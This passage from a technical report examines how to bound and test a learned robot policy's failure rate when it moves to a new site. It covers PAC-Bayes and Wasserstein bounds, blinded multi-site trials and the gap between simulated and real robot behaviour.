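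### Why small differences overwhelm very low rates

Suppose the owner had somehow shown that the policy fails dangerously at most once per million missions at A. If B's mix of missions differs from A's in one mission per 10,000, the total variation bound on B's dangerous failure rate is 101 per million. To keep that bound below 2 per million, the mixes would have to differ by less than one mission in a million.

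Nobody could confirm such a match by watching the site, because ruling out new conditions at that frequency with 95% confidence would take 3 million observed missions at B with no new conditions. Demonstrating the failure rate at B directly would take the same number of missions. Dietterich cites an even lower target, an acceptable risk of one death per 100 million hours for a truck on a freeway.

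The ratio bound is more useful when the original failure rate is low, because it multiplies that rate instead of adding to it. If no condition becomes more than twice as common, the rate at most doubles. However, M, the largest factor by which any condition becomes more common, often depends on the rarest conditions, whose frequencies are the hardest to estimate. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of a demand that engineers expect once in a million but whose true frequency could be higher by one in 10,000, which alone can raise the bound a hundredfold.

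Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, derive a tighter bound for cases where the change has a known mathematical form. They bound the relative change in a rare event's probability when a parameter, such as the average load, changes slightly. The standard bound on this sensitivity contains a factor of about 1/√P, where P is the event's probability. For a one-in-a-million event the factor is about 1,000, and they call the bound "rather useless". Their bound uses Rényi divergence, a family of distance measures that can give extra weight to large frequency ratios. If a quantity follows a bell curve and only its average changes, the factor becomes √(2 ln(1/P)), or about 5.3 for the same event.

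Suppose the average load rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the probability of an overload that causes failure is one in a million at A. The total variation distance between the old and new bell curves is about 4%, so the additive bound rises from one in a million to about 4%. The bound of Dupuis and colleagues rises to about 1.7 in a million. To rely on this smaller bound, the owner has to trust that the loads follow a bell curve even at the extreme weights where failures happen, and a site has very few records of those weights.

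### PAC-Bayes control

The calculations above use a finished policy and a separate test record. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) instead derives a guarantee from the policy's training examples. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning the guarantee holds with a chosen probability and to within a calculated margin.

They sample environments. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as an arrangement of obstacles, a pattern of wind gusts or an object to pick up. They draw N of these independently from a single source, whose distribution they don't need to know. Before looking at them, they fix a starting distribution P₀ over possible policies. Training produces a new distribution P, from which the robot picks a policy at random. With probability at least 1 − δ,

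average cost on new environments ≤ average cost on the N examples + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

If a failed run scores 1 and a successful run scores 0, the average score is the failure rate. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far training has moved the policies from the starting distribution. The margin grows with this divergence, because a policy tailored closely to its examples may succeed partly by chance, and shrinks as the number of examples increases.

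The guarantees from their experiments hold with 99% confidence:

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Simulated vehicle avoiding obstacles | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Simulated arm grasping objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Small drone avoiding obstacles | 1,000, simulated | 88.6% | 18 of 20 real flights |

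The guarantees are fairly close to the measured rates, which is unusual for this kind of theory. The drone result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guarantee covers only simulated obstacle courses and 18 successes in 20 flights are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 72%.

Majumdar and colleagues describe their policies as generalizing to "novel environments", where "novel" means newly drawn from the same distribution as the sample. The proof compares the average over the sample with the average over that distribution, and has no term for any other distribution. If the environments are missions at warehouse A, the guarantee covers more missions at A. To extend it to warehouse B, the designer would need a random sample of warehouses. Even with no failures at 30 sampled warehouses and no penalty for training, the tightest version of the bound guarantees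 only a failure rate of at most 16% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about 12 million environments.

The same paper extends the guarantee to environments from a different source. The designer assumes a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, and the guarantee covers every distribution within that limit. In the test, the simulated vehicle trained among mostly small obstacles and then drove among obstacles whose average radius was 11 centimetres greater. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3% and the measured rate was about 91.8%. The researchers could calculate the required limit, 0.082, because they had chosen both distributions.

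The divergence budget gives a loose bound when failures are rare. The change from 2% to 30% wet floors has a divergence of about 0.58, and the formula in *PAC-Bayes Control* raises A's bound of 0.1% to about 14% at B. A simpler formula in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), which adds the square root of half the divergence to A's bound, gives 54%. Both bounds are valid, but they are much looser than the 1.5% from the frequency ratio, which uses the fact that wet floors in particular became more common.

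### Wasserstein distance and the closed-loop gain

In *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, Herceg and Antunes (2026) object that the earlier penalty for a changed environment does not depend on the policy, so a controller that barely responds to a disturbance receives the same penalty as one that overreacts. They replace the divergence in that penalty with the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how large a change is as well as how often it occurs.

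The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance sand would have to travel, moved as efficiently as possible, to turn a pile shaped like one into a pile shaped like the other. Suppose a draught pushes on the vehicle with exactly 1.0 newton on every mission at A and 1.1 newtons at B. The two sites have no force value in common, so M is infinite and the total variation distance is 100%. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 newtons, which fits the intuition that little has changed.

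The bound for any new distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ is

average cost in the new environment ≤ average cost in the old one + L × ρ

L is the most the cost can change when the disturbance changes by one unit. Herceg and Antunes then use a PAC-Bayes bound for the average cost in the old environment, because the designer has only a finite sample from it.

L depends on the machine and the controller together. In a linear system, multiplying the whole sequence of disturbances by a matrix gives the positions, speeds and commands. L is then the closed-loop gain, the largest factor by which that matrix can amplify a sequence of disturbances. If ρ is 0.08, the penalty is 0.16 for a controller with a gain of 2 and 0.4 for one with a gain of 5. Training minimizes the total, so it favors controllers that amplify disturbances less.

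Herceg and Antunes tested this on a simulated object moving along a line for ten time steps. After they shifted the average disturbance, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound was too low at every training set size they tried. The robust bound held, and the controller trained with it also had a lower control cost. However, they chose a shift within the assumed distance of 0.08, so the experiment confirms that the method works when the assumed distance is right but doesn't help anyone choose that distance for a real site.

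The general theorem covers any controller for which the designer can bound L and show that extreme costs are rare enough. The practical method applies only to linear time-invariant systems, in which the response is proportional to the disturbance and the rules don't change over time. A neural network that steers from camera images is not linear, and neither is a tire that grips until it suddenly slides. Near such a slide, a tiny change in force can produce a large change in position, so a valid bound on L might be too large to be useful.

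The theorem also bounds an average cost, such as the distance from the intended path, not the probability of a dangerous failure. A failure either happens or doesn't, so its cost jumps from 0 to 1 and L has no finite value. The owner could use the average cost to get a rough limit on the probability. If every dangerous failure involves a cost of at least 1 and the average cost is at most 0.02, then at most 2% of missions can include one, which is a far weaker limit than one in a million.

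### When nobody knows the distance

All of these bounds require some knowledge of how B differs from A, and the owner may have little of it before the vehicle starts work at B. This is a serious objection, but how serious depends on the kind of difference.

The owner can estimate simple frequencies without running the learned policy. Suppose someone logs 400 trips by the forklifts already working at B, and 120 of them cross wet floors. With 95% confidence, the wet share is at most about 34%, which raises the bound from 1.5% to 1.7%. The wet share at A needs no estimate, because Bishop and Povyakalo's method uses the number of wet missions the vehicle completed. Even if all 400 trips were on ordinary wet or dry floors, other conditions could make up as much as 0.75% of B's missions, which brings the total to about 2.4%. Each of the three figures behind this total could be wrong 5% of the time,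 so confidence in the result is at least 85%. A survey in July may also underestimate how often floors are wet in November.

The ratio is much harder to estimate for camera images and other high-dimensional data. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation* notes that much of the existing research assumes that the ratio has a known maximum or is itself known exactly. Using a Wasserstein distance raises another difficulty, because designers have to decide how to measure the differences, and no formula can determine how many degrees of slope are equivalent to a given loss of grip. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the main question as which changes in the environment designers should consider plausible.

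Another response is to assume an explicit limit on how much B can differ from A. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes two common forms, a limit on the frequency ratio and a limit on a divergence. The ratio is more practical here because the owner can turn it into a rule for the site. If the highest acceptable bound is 1%, M can be at most 10, so at most 20% of missions can be on wet floors. Warehouse staff can check that, but they could do very little with an instruction to keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence below 0.08. Assuming a limit provides no evidence about B, but it means the owner knows what to measure. Conservative Bayesian methods also start from an explicit assumption, in their case a stated degree of belief that B is no worse than A.

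The owner can also run a few trials at the new site. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, compare the results of such trials with a PAC-Bayes bound from training. Their method classifies the new environment as "out-of-distribution" if the robot does significantly worse than the bound allows, "within distribution" if it does significantly better than a matching lower bound, and "unknown" otherwise. The designer sets the maximum error rate for each of the first two verdicts. Changes that don't affect performance, such as a different wall color, don't trigger an alarm.

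In one experiment, a robot arm had learned in simulation to grasp mugs, with a guaranteed failure rate of at most 10%. When the researchers gave the real arm bowls instead, the method raised an alarm after three attempts. Smaller changes were harder to classify. In simulated drone flights, the method often returned "unknown" when the new courses were only slightly harder or easier than the originals.

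This works well for dropped bowls but poorly for rare and dangerous failures. With no failures at A, the lower bound is zero or less, so no performance at B could produce the verdict "within distribution", and the method could only raise an alarm or return "unknown". If the true rate at B were 1.5%, the inequality that Farid and colleagues use would need about 7,600 missions to detect the rise from 0.1%, and about 115 of those would include a dangerous failure. An exact binomial test would usually raise the alarm by the second dangerous failure, but someone may have been hurt by then.

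## Physical trials under deliberately changed conditions

An owner can find some failures before the move by deliberately changing conditions at the old site, as with the wetted aisle at warehouse A, and comparing results with and without the change. Most of the published trials described here use robot arms that handle household objects, with success rates from zero to 100%. They show how to run such a trial and how much a change can hurt a learned policy.

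### Running a fair comparison

Testers have to decide what counts as success before the first run. Abuelsamen found that 98 of 113 papers on robot hands state a success criterion and that no two state the same one. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the object stays 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation. Only 70 of the papers report how many trials they used to calculate their success rates.

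The choice of measure can change which policy ranks first. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four learned policies on moving items from one bin to another. One policy ranked third on average time per item, but first on how often it was faster than a person operating the same robot by remote control.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025) compared policies trained on hundreds of tasks with policies trained on a single task. The team ran 1,800 trials on two-armed robots, with 50 trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. Arkhangelskiy calls the study the most rigorous test of real robots so far.

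The team grouped the trials into bundles, each with one starting arrangement of objects. Within each bundle, the team ran every policy in the comparison once, in random order. Before each trial, the operator moved the objects until they matched a picture of the intended scene laid over the live camera image. The operator did not know which policy was about to run.

Random order keeps a slow change, such as fading daylight, from counting against whichever policy runs last. Blinding matters because the operator makes judgments, such as when to end an attempt and how to answer yes-or-no questions about it. A separate group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. An error of that size hardly matters when a policy succeeds half the time, but it would obscure a dangerous failure rate of one in a thousand.

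Even 50 trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 25 of them succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 37% to 63%. (This interval and the others below use Wilson's formula, which works reasonably well for small samples.) If a change of conditions lowered the success rate from 76% to 50%, 50 trials before and 50 after would have about an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and they would often miss smaller ones. The TRI team warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, and Arkhangelskiy found no confidence intervals in any of 13 recent papers.

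The same protocol works for one policy under two conditions. The owner of the pallet vehicle could run wet and dry missions in random order, with the same pallets on the same routes. The operator will know which missions are wet, so it would be better to have instruments record the stopping distance and the deviation from the planned path, and to set limits for both in advance.

### Comparisons across many sites

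Trials that need carefully staged scenes can be run in only a few places. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) instead let evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks. Each evaluator ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which, and recorded a preference. The researchers combined 612 such comparisons into a ranking of seven policies.

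The usual way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability score θ and sets the probability that policy A beats policy B at

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Atreya and colleagues point out that their data violate the model's assumption that every comparison takes place under identical conditions, because a task that is far too hard for both policies can't be used to tell which is better. They therefore added terms for task difficulty, which they estimated from the preferences. As a check, they ran every policy on every task. The ranking from scattered comparisons was closer to the results of this exhaustive test than conventional testing at one site was.

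Critics have focused on the statistics. Arkhangelskiy objects that the ranking has no confidence intervals or paired tests. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, add that nothing controls the chance of a wrong ranking, which can be high when trials are few. Seven policies form 21 pairs, so a 5% chance of error in each verdict would produce about one wrong verdict on average. Their method limits the probability of even one wrong verdict and leaves a pair unranked until there is enough evidence. It needed up to 50% fewer trials than other methods that offer such a guarantee.

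The criticism is fair, but a better ranking would still not tell an owner how often a policy fails. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates as well as rankings, from 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites. To check whether the rankings depend on the choice of sites, the researchers repeatedly split the sites into two random halves. The halves agreed on the order of about 85% of policy pairs on two types of robot, but on only 59% on a third type, which is little better than guessing.

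The rankings also changed with the kind of test. In one test the policies attempted unfamiliar tasks without preparation, and in the other they first trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site. On one robot arm, the policy π0.5 ranked last of five without the demonstrations and first with them. A leaderboard of policies tested without such training could therefore mislead an owner who plans to train a policy on site.

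### Changes of light, objects and equipment

Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, tested the same robot-arm policies under familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The three tasks were placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and pushing a connector into a socket with about 3 millimetres of clearance. In the familiar condition, the scene was lit evenly at 980 lux. For the unfamiliar condition, the researchers changed the tablecloth and background, lit the scene from one side at 560 lux and randomized the positions of the objects. Each policy ran 30 times per task in each condition.

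The best policy succeeded in 84.4% of its 90 familiar runs and 72.2% of its 90 unfamiliar ones. The 95% interval for this 12-point drop runs from almost zero to about 24 points, so the unfamiliar conditions probably lowered the success rate, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The researchers also report that their training method's lead over a rival method grew from 3.3 to 4.4 points under the unfamiliar conditions, which means it had four extra successes in 90 runs instead of three.

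The trials changed the light, the background and the positions all at once, so the results don't show which of these lowered performance. Testing each change separately would take four sets of 90 runs per policy, one for each change and one for the familiar condition. But if each change lowered performance by only 4 points, detecting that reliably would take about 1,400 runs per condition.

The TRI team tested two kinds of change separately. In some trials, they moved a task to a robot station that had supplied no training data for it. In others, they replaced key objects with unfamiliar ones, using at least five new versions of each, and added clutter. Success rates fell on most tasks when conditions changed. Policies trained on a single task beat a general policy with no task-specific tuning under familiar conditions and at the new station, but with unfamiliar objects the difference was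 not statistically significant. This suggests, though only indirectly, that new objects hurt the specialized policies more than a new station did.

These results probably understate how much a change in conditions can harm performance. The team first tried various changes informally, then avoided those that would have made many runs fail. That is sensible in research, because a test that every policy fails cannot show which policy is better, but a certifier would want to know about the changes the team left out.

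Some changes in conditions corrupt the sensor measurements a policy receives. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*, studied cameras that measure distance, which often return gaps or false surfaces around transparent and reflective objects. A 3D policy locates a point by multiplying the measured distance by the direction of the camera ray, so a 2% error at 1.5 metres moves the point by 3 centimetres. In simulation, realistic errors of this kind made the success rate collapse, and training on equally noisy data recovered only part of the loss. If warehouse B wraps its pallets in shiny film and A does not, the owner should test film separately, even though a person would hardly notice the difference.

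Changing one factor at a time has a weakness of its own, which is that factors can combine. Suppose the pallet vehicle brakes at the limit of its tires' grip. Its stopping distance from speed v is

d = v² / [2g(μ cos θ − sin θ)]

where g is the acceleration of gravity, μ is the grip and θ is the angle of the downhill slope. Take a speed of 1.5 metres per second, a grip of 0.6 on dry floors and 0.3 on wet ones, and a ramp with a 10% slope.

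| | Level floor | Ramp, going down |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 19 cm | 23 cm |
| Wet | 38 cm | 58 cm |

Water alone adds 19 centimetres and the ramp alone adds 4, so someone who tested them separately would expect about 42 centimetres on a wet ramp, but the true figure is 58. The owner can find this out only by testing the two together. The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added, and three factors with two settings each already give eight.

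### Homes the robot had never entered

Adcock (2026), chief executive of the American company Figure, announced that in September 2026 it had tested a humanoid robot in 30 unfamiliar rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area without training it further. The robot, controlled by the Helix 2.5 model, tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. It completed 237 of 420 blinded trials, or 56%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

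腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, another Chinese report, says that the robot passed the tidying task only if it put away all 13 to 15 toys. If a person had to intervene for safety, the trial counted as a failure. Figure used one fixed version of the model for each task, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that the test objects did not appear in the task-specific training data. The robot had learned all three chores in other places, so only the homes and the objects were new.

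If the 420 trials were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 52% to 61%. But results may cluster by home, just as the pallet vehicle's may cluster by day. In the extreme case there would be only 30 independent results, and the interval would widen to between 39% and 72%. Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if it determines everything. With N trials in total and m in each home, the effective number of trials is

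N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ at 0.2, 14 trials in each of 30 homes give about as much information as 117 independent trials, while all 420 trials in a single home would give about as much as five.

Nguyen and colleagues found much lower success rates in unfamiliar places. None of their eight systems exceeded 13% in any category of task. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 31% on the tasks evaluators rated easiest to 0.4% on the hardest. These results probably differ from Figure's mainly because evaluators made up new tasks as they went, whereas Helix 2.5 had trained for its three chores. The robots and task difficulty also differed.

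π0.5 shows the same contrast within one model. Published in 2025, it is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. Its developers trained it on data from several robots and the web so that it could work in homes that were not in its training data. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, its success rate was also at or below 13% on unprepared tasks. After training on 100 demonstrations per task at the test site, it succeeded in 84% of trials on one type of robot arm and 94% on a two-armed robot.

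| Policy and conditions | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy of Chen and colleagues, familiar scene | 90 | 84% | 76–91% |
| Same policy, new light, background and positions | 90 | 72% | 62–80% |
| π0.5 on one arm, trained at the test site | 125 | 84% | 77–89% |
| π0.5 on two arms, trained at the test site | 125 | 94% | 88–97% |
| Helix 2.5, known chores in 30 new homes | 420 | 56% | 52–61% if trials are independent |

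The rows come from different robots and tasks, so the table can't rank the changes precisely. Still, a trained policy dropped only about 12 points with a new tablecloth and new lighting, while π0.5's success rate fell to a small fraction of its earlier level on tasks it hadn't been prepared for in new places. The pallet vehicle would do the same job at warehouse B as at A, so Figure's test is the closer comparison.

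### Trials in factories and warehouses

Nguyen and colleagues ran trials at 124 sites, including factories in China. Their main results combine the factories with homes, offices, libraries and food courts, so they don't give a separate success rate for factories. The trials do show that such testing is practical. Up to 30 full-time operators ran them over 41 days, and the researchers mounted some of the robots on trolleys to move them.

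Arkhangelskiy tested a task that warehouses need, picking items from one bin and placing them in another. He recorded about 990 runs at a single station, 396 of them by people operating the robot remotely. The items were wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, and the policies had trained on all four. Even with no change in conditions, the best policy took about seven times as long per item as the remote operators. The experiment provides a baseline for order picking but no evidence of how the policies would perform in a second warehouse.

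A warehouse version of Figure's test would run the same vehicle, with the same policy, in 30 warehouses and report the number of missions and failures for each site. An owner could use these counts to estimate ρ. If failures were spread evenly over the 30 sites, a clean record at one site would be fairly good evidence about the next. If three sites produced nearly all the failures, the owner would want to know what those three had in common.

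### Variety in the training data

A policy can learn to rely on incidental features of the site where it trained. If every demonstration at warehouse A includes the same yellow post at the end of the aisle, the policy may use the post to decide when to turn. Training at many sites should prevent this, since no single post appears at all of them.

For comparison, Figure trained a second policy with the same architecture, settings and task-specific data, but without first training it on Index, a large collection of recordings of human behaviour. This policy succeeded 9% of the time in the 30 homes, compared with 56% for Helix 2.5. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap, even if each home counts as a single trial. According to 爱范儿, none of the tasks made up more than 1.90% of Index, so household chores like the test tasks did not dominate the collection. The same article reports that Helix 2.5,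 with half as much task-specific data, succeeded as often in homes where it had not trained as its predecessor did at a single site where that model had trained.

The TRI team found a similar benefit from broad training. They trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, from more than 500 of their own tasks and from public data, and then tuned it for single tasks. When real robots set a breakfast table, the tuned model did better with 15% of the demonstrations than a policy trained from scratch did with all of them. In simulation, its advantage over single-task policies was larger under changed conditions than under familiar ones.

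Neither experiment isolates the effect of variety, because the broadly trained policies also had much more data. The TRI team came closer in a simulated test, training models on a quarter, half or all of its own tasks and then tuning each on a small amount of data for a new task. Performance on the new task rose steadily with the number of earlier tasks. But the models trained on fewer tasks also had fewer hours of demonstrations, and the team varied tasks, not places. To separate the effects of variety and quantity, an experimenter would keep the number of demonstrations constant, for example by comparing 1,000 from one warehouse with 50 from each of 20.

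Figure also describes a scaling law, a regular relation between the amount of human data and the robot's performance, as reported in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Such a law could help a developer predict how much more data is needed to reach a target. But many different curves fit the two success rates of 9% and 56%, and a curve for average success on household chores may not predict rare failures. More data could fix the common mistakes first and leave the rare ones almost unchanged.

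### Dangerous failures inside the success rates

Evaluators in the study by Nguyen and colleagues could stop any run that threatened to damage the robot or the objects around it, and such a run scored zero. They ended testing early for safety in two of the 100 combinations of policy and task. One policy got a single attempt at a drawer, and another got nine attempts at a microwave door. Both had trained on the same demonstrations as their competitors, one of which opened the drawer in all 25 of its trials. The average success rates do not show that these two tests were cut short.

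Trials commonly score a safety stop as an ordinary failure. Arkhangelskiy puts it in the same class as an item that falls out of reach, and Figure counted a safety intervention the same way as an unfolded towel. This keeps a developer from hiding dangerous runs, but the total doesn't show how many of Helix 2.5's 183 failures involved an intervention. Owners who commission such trials should ask for a separate count of interventions.

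Even if that count were zero, the upper confidence bound from Figure's 420 trials would be about 0.7% per chore, and higher if results cluster by home. Testing under deliberately harsh conditions can help a little, because a weakness that appears once in 10,000 ordinary missions may appear once in 50 on a flooded ramp. The owner still has to weight that result by how often B's ramp floods.

Short trials also miss the effects of slow wear. A six-week trial on new tires does not test how well a vehicle will grip after two years. The owner can repeat the trial with worn tires, a scratched lens and an old battery, provided somebody knows how these parts age and thinks to test them together.

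Changes that nobody anticipated are harder to deal with. Real sites have an advantage over staged tests because they include conditions that no tester listed. Suppose one warehouse in 20 has a feature that confuses the policy, such as a mirrored wall. A random sample of 30 warehouses would have a 79% chance of including at least one with that feature. If only one warehouse in 100 had it, the chance would be 26%. In either case, the vehicle would also have to encounter the feature during the trial for the problem to show up.

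## What simulation adds and where it misleads

A simulator can send the pallet vehicle past mirrored walls and down flooded ramps thousands of times without endangering anyone. But someone has to think of a hazard before the simulator can include it, and the results only describe behavior under simulated physics and images. Engineers call the difference between a policy's behavior in simulation and on the physical machine the sim-to-real gap.

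### Three uses of a simulated trial

The most direct use of simulation is to estimate a failure rate, as physical trials do, by running missions in the proportions expected at the site. Simulation makes very large numbers of runs practical. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran 30,000 simulated robot tasks in under 14 hours on one graphics card. At that pace, 3 million runs without a failure, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a million per run, would take about eight weeks. The hard part is then showing that the policy fails no more often on the real machine than in the simulator.

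A tester can also search for failures. One method, adaptive stress testing, uses a second program trained by reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. Even a rare failure found this way gives the developer something to repair. But the share of these runs that fail can't be used as a failure rate, because the search steers the runs toward failure.

Importance sampling can correct the failure rate from such lopsided tests. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which the tester multiplies each result by the condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose 1% of missions at warehouse B cross standing water, and the tester makes 5,000 of 10,000 simulated missions cross it. If 40 of those 5,000 fail and all the other missions succeed, the raw failure rate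 is 0.4%. Each mission that crosses water has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, so the corrected rate is 40 × 0.02 / 10,000, or 8 failures per 100,000 missions.

The last use of simulation is to map where success turns into failure. The tester varies conditions such as load and grip over wide ranges and fits a curve that separates successful runs from failed ones. An operator could turn the curve into a rule, such as a maximum load for a given floor. Some methods also verify a safe region statistically.

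### ROBOGATE's map of failures

Kim, who works for the Korean company AgentAI, mapped the failures of a scripted pick-and-place controller over 30,000 runs, none of which used a learned policy. Of the runs, 20,000 used a simulated Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper and varied eight parameters: the object's friction, mass, size, shape, off-center weight and starting position, the number of obstacles, and the error in the arm's joint positions. The other 10,000 used a different arm with a suction gripper and varied only five parameters.

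In the first stage, Kim used Latin hypercube sampling to spread 10,000 runs per arm evenly over the possible conditions. This method divides each parameter's range into equal slices and places a run in every slice. The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of its runs. For the second stage, Kim split each continuous parameter's range into ten bins and kept those with success rates between 30% and 70%. He placed another 10,000 Franka runs there, with extra runs on slippery, heavy objects, and 63.9% succeeded. The arm and controller were the same in both stages, but the success rate depended on where Kim placed the runs, so neither rate estimates how the controller would do in a factory.

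From the Franka runs he fitted a formula for the friction μ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass m kilograms:

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. The paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not follow from the formula. Kim suggests using 50% thresholds as operating limits, for example by refusing objects with friction below 0.49. That seems a poor limit, since the arm would fail about half the time at that friction. ROBOGATE's pass mark is a 92% success rate. On the fitted curve, a 100-gram object reaches 92% only at a friction of about 1.11, and a one-kilogram object does not reach it anywhere in the simulated range. A limit for dangerous failures would have to be even further from the 50% line, where a search focused on that line places few runs.

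The second stage improved the map only modestly. Kim measured the chance that a fitted risk model gives a failed run a higher risk than a successful one, and it rose from 75.4% to 78.0%. The first-stage model was fitted to half as many Franka runs, so some of the gain may come from more data rather than from where Kim collected it.

### 97.65% in one simulator, 0 of 68 in another

Kim then tested learned policies. He trained GR00T N1.6, a VLA model from NVIDIA, on demonstrations from LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks that runs in the simulator MuJoCo. The model succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO trials. When Kim ran the same trained model on 68 pick-and-place scenarios in another simulator, Isaac Sim, it missed the object every time. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68. Kim concludes that "academic benchmark performance does not predict industrial deployment readiness".

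All seven VLA models, counting GR00T before and after the extra training, scored zero, even with ordinary lighting and centered objects. The scripted controller never failed. A shared cause is therefore likely, and it could be the simulator's images or the software that connects the models to the robot. Kim suspects a mismatch in the scale of movements for one model, which collided in 66 of its 68 runs. He argues that the scripted controller's success rules out a fault in the setup. But a scripted controller presumably doesn't need to interpret camera images or have its commands converted from a model's format, so its success is weak evidence that those parts work.

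Kim also changed more than the simulator. Kim states in one passage that the scene, camera and instructions stayed fixed, but later lists different objects, tables, layouts and camera positions. Such changes alone can sharply lower scores. Kim cites earlier work in which models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to near zero in the same simulator after testers moved objects or reworded instructions.

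No physical robot was tested, so nobody knows which simulator, if either, matches a real arm. Kim plans 500 physical runs to check the friction and mass map. His company develops ROBOGATE, so it has an interest in showing that buyers need such a test. The result is still a good reason to distrust a supplier's score from a single simulator, but it is weak evidence that the model would fail in a factory.

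ROBOGATE also combines its measurements into a "confidence score" out of 100. The trained GR00T model scored 49 without picking up any objects, largely because it had no collisions and finished quickly. Having no collisions in 68 runs is still consistent with a collision rate of up to 4.3% at 95% confidence, and a policy that never grasps an object has little chance to drop or crush one.

### Drops under changed conditions

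Comparing conditions within one simulator avoids some of these problems. The robotics company X Square Robot did this with a benchmark of 44 tasks, described in its *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). The company trained policies on demonstrations recorded in a plain green booth, then tested them under both similar and changed conditions. The changed conditions always had a different background, lighting and table surface, and many tasks also had different objects, layouts or instructions. The company's own policy had the best results, but its success rate on tabletop tasks fell from 53.9% under similar conditions to 34.3% under changed ones.

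Results on individual tasks differed widely from the average. This policy's success rate fell from 90% to zero at putting a cup on a plate, but rose from zero to 32.5% at picking objects off a turntable. On three tasks for a robot that drives between workplaces, it fell from 58% to 5%, although only the background and the look of the tables had changed. The best physical robot arm in the trials by Chen and colleagues lost about 12 points after similar changes. The tasks and policies differ too much for a direct comparison, but simulated changes of scenery may hurt some policies more than real ones would.

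Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) separate the kinds of change in *MESA*. They trained seven policies on simulated demonstrations and tested each under five sets of conditions. The table gives success rates for π0.5, which had the highest average.

| Test conditions | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, new surrounding objects | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| New positions, or the other arm has to act | 68.6% | 70.5% |
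| New examples of familiar kinds of object | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| New kinds of object | 26.4% | 18.6% |

Each row covers a different set of tasks, so the second can exceed the first. When the researchers compared matching tasks, most policies also did worse with new positions. New kinds of object reduced performance by far the most. If the same holds for the pallet vehicle, its owner should worry less about a rearranged warehouse than about a type of pallet that never appeared at A.

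GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose AI model with no training for the two-armed tasks, succeeded in 41.2% of the familiar tasks and 52.4% of those with new kinds of object. Neither set was more familiar to this model than the other, so it had no advantage to lose when the objects were new. The model typically took 13 times as long to compute its commands as the robot took to carry them out, which is much too slow for a moving vehicle.

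### Checks against physical robots

Both benchmarks compare some of their results with real ones. X Square Robot built simulated copies of eight physical tasks and ran one policy, trained only on real demonstrations, on both versions. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.74 for all eight tasks and 0.96 for the five easier ones. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect rising linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) On a task of placing a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. In the simulator, a failed attempt could fold the glasses' legs, and the policy could not recover from that.

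A simulated robot can succeed about as often as a real one and still behave differently. In the task of putting a spoon in a bowl, the robot succeeded in all the real trials and 80% of the simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten attempts in the run the report describes. For a vehicle near people, ten attempts at lifting a pallet could be far more dangerous than one. The comparison also covers only one policy in the familiar booth, so it doesn't show whether the fall from 53.9% to 34.3% would occur on physical robots.

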